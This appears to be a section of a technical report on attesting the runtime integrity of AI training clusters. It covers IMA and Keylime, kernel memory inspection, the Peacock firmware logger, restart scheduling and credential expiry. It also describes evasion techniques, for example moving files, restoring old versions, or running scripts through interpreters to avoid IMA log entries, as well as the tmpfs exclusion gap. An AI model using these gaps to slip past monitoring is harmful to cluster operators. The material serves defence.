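1. The operator installs a policy. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, most recent kernels already include IMA, and on Fedora and Debian the policy goes in `/etc/ima/ima-policy`. The rule `measure func=BPRM_CHECK`, for example, covers every program that the kernel executes.
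2. When a program opens or executes a file that a rule covers, the kernel first hashes the file's contents.
3. The kernel adds the hash and the file's path to IMA's own log, and extends PCR 10 with a hash of that entry.
4. The verifier requests a quote that includes PCR 10, replays the log against it, and compares each file's hash with a list of approved files. At the next check it needs only the new entries.

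If the intruder on day 10 runs an exploit from a file, IMA records the file's hash before the exploit starts. Even with full control of the kernel, the intruder cannot remove that entry from PCR 10, so the next check should fail. But if the intruder injects code into a program that is already running, IMA records nothing. *TPM-Attest* confirmed in tests that IMA measures a file when a program invokes it and does not detect later changes in memory.

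Measurements made after the kernel is compromised are also unreliable, because the kernel does the hashing. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews several extensions of IMA and finds that they all depend on an uncompromised kernel.

Appraisal makes IMA block files as well as record them. The kernel compares a file with a hash or signature stored alongside it and refuses access if they do not match. This stops an unsigned program before it runs, but it can also block legitimate software. openEuler's *Common Issues and Solutions* warns that installing packages from a different service pack can fail under appraisal, because the distribution changed its signing certificates and the older kernel cannot check the new signatures. On a cluster, running measurement alone is sensible until the log contains no unexpected entries.

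IMA caused no noticeable slowdown when Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues compiled a Linux kernel as root, even though compilation opens a great many files. Their policy covered every executed file and every file root read. In their system, Keylime could detect a violation from the log and quote in under a second. They did not test model files, which are far larger. If root loads 1 TB of weights and the kernel hashes 2 GB per second, the hashing takes more than eight minutes, so the policy should exclude the weights and leave their verification to the job.

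Standard IMA does not separate one container's events from another's in its log, according to *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025). On a shared node, a tenant who receives the log to check their own job could therefore see which files other tenants use. Ferro and colleagues add separate measurements for each container and report that verification stays fast however many containers are running.

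### Running Keylime continuously

Ruffin and colleagues studied this arrangement by running Keylime with IMA in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (IEEE, 2025). Besides the false failures after operating system updates, they found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection, according to *PRA-TLS*.

Wang (2025), also at the University of Illinois, described what appear to be the same experiments to the developers of IMA. In a simulated deployment, IMA measured everything, and Keylime's policy determined which directories to ignore. Wang reported three ways to run code without a useful log entry:

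- **Moving a file.** An attacker runs a program in an ignored directory, which produces an entry that Keylime skips. The attacker then moves the program elsewhere on the same file system and runs it again, and IMA adds no new entry.
- **Restoring an old version.** Suppose a node has run a vulnerable program and later its replacement, so the log contains both. If the attacker puts the old version back at the same path, running it produces no third entry, because IMA omits an entry identical to an earlier one. Building the kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, which permits duplicates, should close this gap.
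- **Passing a script to an interpreter.** Executing a script directly puts it in the log. Starting it with a command such as `python train.py` may record only Python.

Since Linux 6.14, interpreters can check a script with the kernel before running it, which lets IMA measure the script, but each interpreter's developers have to add this check. IMA's developers had also discussed measuring files again after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code when Wang wrote.

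The sample policy in an older edition of Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* also excludes tmpfs, the file system that Linux keeps in memory. A stateless node that unpacks its whole root image into tmpfs would produce an almost empty IMA log under this policy and could still pass every check.

*PRA-TLS* describes dynamically generated policies as the remedy for these problems, though the verifier must still monitor the nodes continuously. Generating the policy is easier on a cluster with a fixed image than on ordinary servers, because the build system can list the hash of every file in the image and nothing in the image changes until the next restart. This removes the main cause of the false alarms and leaves no old versions of programs on the node, although an attacker could still copy one onto it.

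Stored IMA logs can also help date an intrusion that staff discover later. Red Hat proposes keeping a tamper-resistant history of which attestation key belonged to which TPM. If someone compromises Keylime's registrar, investigators can use this history to work out which stored records they can no longer trust.

### Checking the running kernel

Finding the day-10 intruder in memory requires a tool that inspects the kernel while it runs. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) describe such a technique, developed with the NSA, which periodically collects evidence about running software and sends it to a separate component to evaluate. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Alexander, 2025) combines runtime inspection with IMA and the TPM. The attestation program can use its signing key only after IMA and the TPM establish that it started correctly. It then calls LKIM, a kernel measurement tool,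 to check the running system.

MITRE's *Periodic/Continuous Integrity Measurement and Remote Attestation* lists page tables, processes and overall memory as things a device could measure after boot. These are difficult to check because much of a kernel's memory changes constantly in normal operation. An intruder may also undo a change just before a check, or feed false data to a measuring tool that runs on the kernel it inspects. Keylime supports only boot logs, IMA logs and PCR values, so an operator would need a separate tool to measure memory.

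MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, treats the identity of an application's image and the state of the running system as separate layers of evidence. It divides the running system into kernel and applications, and maps a set of controls for AI workloads to the layers. A verifier built this way could not take a clean boot as proof that the running kernel is clean.

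### Peacock: recording what the firmware does

Boot measurements have a similar gap inside the firmware. PCR 0 identifies the firmware that started, but an exploit such as LogoFAIL can change the firmware's behaviour afterwards. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) records that behaviour.

UEFI programs call the firmware through two tables of functions. The current specification defines 45 boot services, for tasks such as loading a program, and 20 runtime services, for tasks such as changing a setting. Peacock is a firmware driver that loads early in the DXE phase and replaces the addresses in both tables with those of its own functions. It passes each call on unchanged and records the caller, arguments and result. It hashes each record into a dedicated PCR and saves the log on the boot partition.

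After start-up, a program in the operating system sends the log and a quote to a server. The server replays the log and then searches it for suspicious patterns. Peacock also checks whether another driver has changed the tables. If that driver is not on an approved list, Peacock can halt the boot or raise an alert.

In tests on virtual machines that booted Windows 11 with TianoCore's firmware, Peacock detected all four bootkits: Glupteba, BlackLotus, LoJax and MosaicRegressor. On physical hardware, the researchers tested only the logging driver, on one laptop with Ubuntu. They noticed no effect on booting but published no timings or false alarm rate.

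The results don't carry over directly to a GPU cluster. One rule for BlackLotus raises an alert when GRUB starts, which is suspicious on a Windows machine but normal on most Linux nodes. Another also matches legitimate boot loaders. An operator would need new rules and a record of normal boots for each server model.

Peacock also runs with the same privileges as the malware it looks for, so a capable attacker could interfere with it, and it records nothing before it loads. An intruder in the operating system can stop the log from reaching the server, so the server should treat a missing log as a failure. Installation is probably the largest obstacle, because Peacock has to be part of the firmware image. Where Boot Guard or PSB protects the whole image, only the server maker can add it. Even with Peacock installed, the log covers only the boot and would not contain the intrusion on day 10.

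### What a restart costs

Restarting a node produces new boot measurements and removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory. Suppose a training job uses 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each, and it takes 30 minutes to save a checkpoint, restart and attest the nodes, test the GPUs and resume. Each restart then takes 4,096 GPU-hours.

| Interval between restarts | Average time until the intruder is removed | GPU time lost |
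|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2.1% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.07% |

The second column assumes that a break-in is equally likely at any time. It also assumes that the intruder cannot return at once, which is true only if the new image fixes the flaw. The 30 minutes is only an assumption, and false attestation failures can lengthen the pause unless spare nodes are ready.

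Restarting a few nodes at a time may stop the job for longer than restarting them all at once. With 16 spares, the operator would have to swap nodes 64 times. If the job pauses for five minutes at each swap, the pauses add up to more than five hours. The operator can save time by restarting all the nodes when the job has to stop anyway, for a hardware failure or a firmware update.

Even daily restarts are too infrequent to prevent theft. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder can copy 1 TB of weights in about 13 minutes. Restarts mainly limit how long an intruder can watch a run or tamper with it, so the cluster also needs limits on outgoing traffic to guard against theft.

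The operator should trigger the restart through the BMC, because a compromised kernel could fake a restart. The restart must be full, because starting a new kernel with kexec does not reset the boot PCRs. The reset counter in the next quote should confirm that the node restarted.

### Credentials, read-only images and device attestation

If a credential expires after an hour, an intruder who copies it to another machine can use it for at most that long. Expiry does little against an intruder who stays on the node, because the node still passes attestation and receives a new credential every hour. The verifier can limit how long this continues by setting a maximum boot age. It records when each node's reset counter last changed and stops renewing the node's credentials after, say, seven days. Nodes must then restart on schedule to keep their access, and a job that runs past the limit will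 lose its data connection.

Renewal also has to work during software updates. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests giving each authorisation an explicit validity period and a software version. A new instance receives its key only after passing attestation, and the old instance loses access once its unfinished requests are complete. On a training cluster, the equivalent is to keep the old credentials valid until the job has saved its checkpoint.

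A read-only root image with dm-verity keeps even an intruder with root access from altering system programs. The intruder can still write to temporary directories and memory. Mounting the writable directories with `noexec` blocks direct execution from them, but an interpreter can still read and run a script stored there. Lockdown mode does not stop an intruder who exploits a kernel flaw.

Device attestation covers hardware that the host's PCRs do not cover. The verifier can request SPDM measurements from a GPU or network card during a run as well as at boot, and the card signs them with its own key. A compromised host could relay the request to a healthy card in another server, so the inventory should link each card's certificate to its node. A valid result does not verify the host's kernel, and it may reflect only the firmware the card loaded at start-up.

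For most clusters, the useful combination that takes the least work is a read-only image, IMA with hashes from the build system, and credentials that require a boot within the past week. Checking IMA measurements every minute can reveal an unapproved program within about a minute of its start. The weekly restart limits how long an intruder who never runs a new file can stay.
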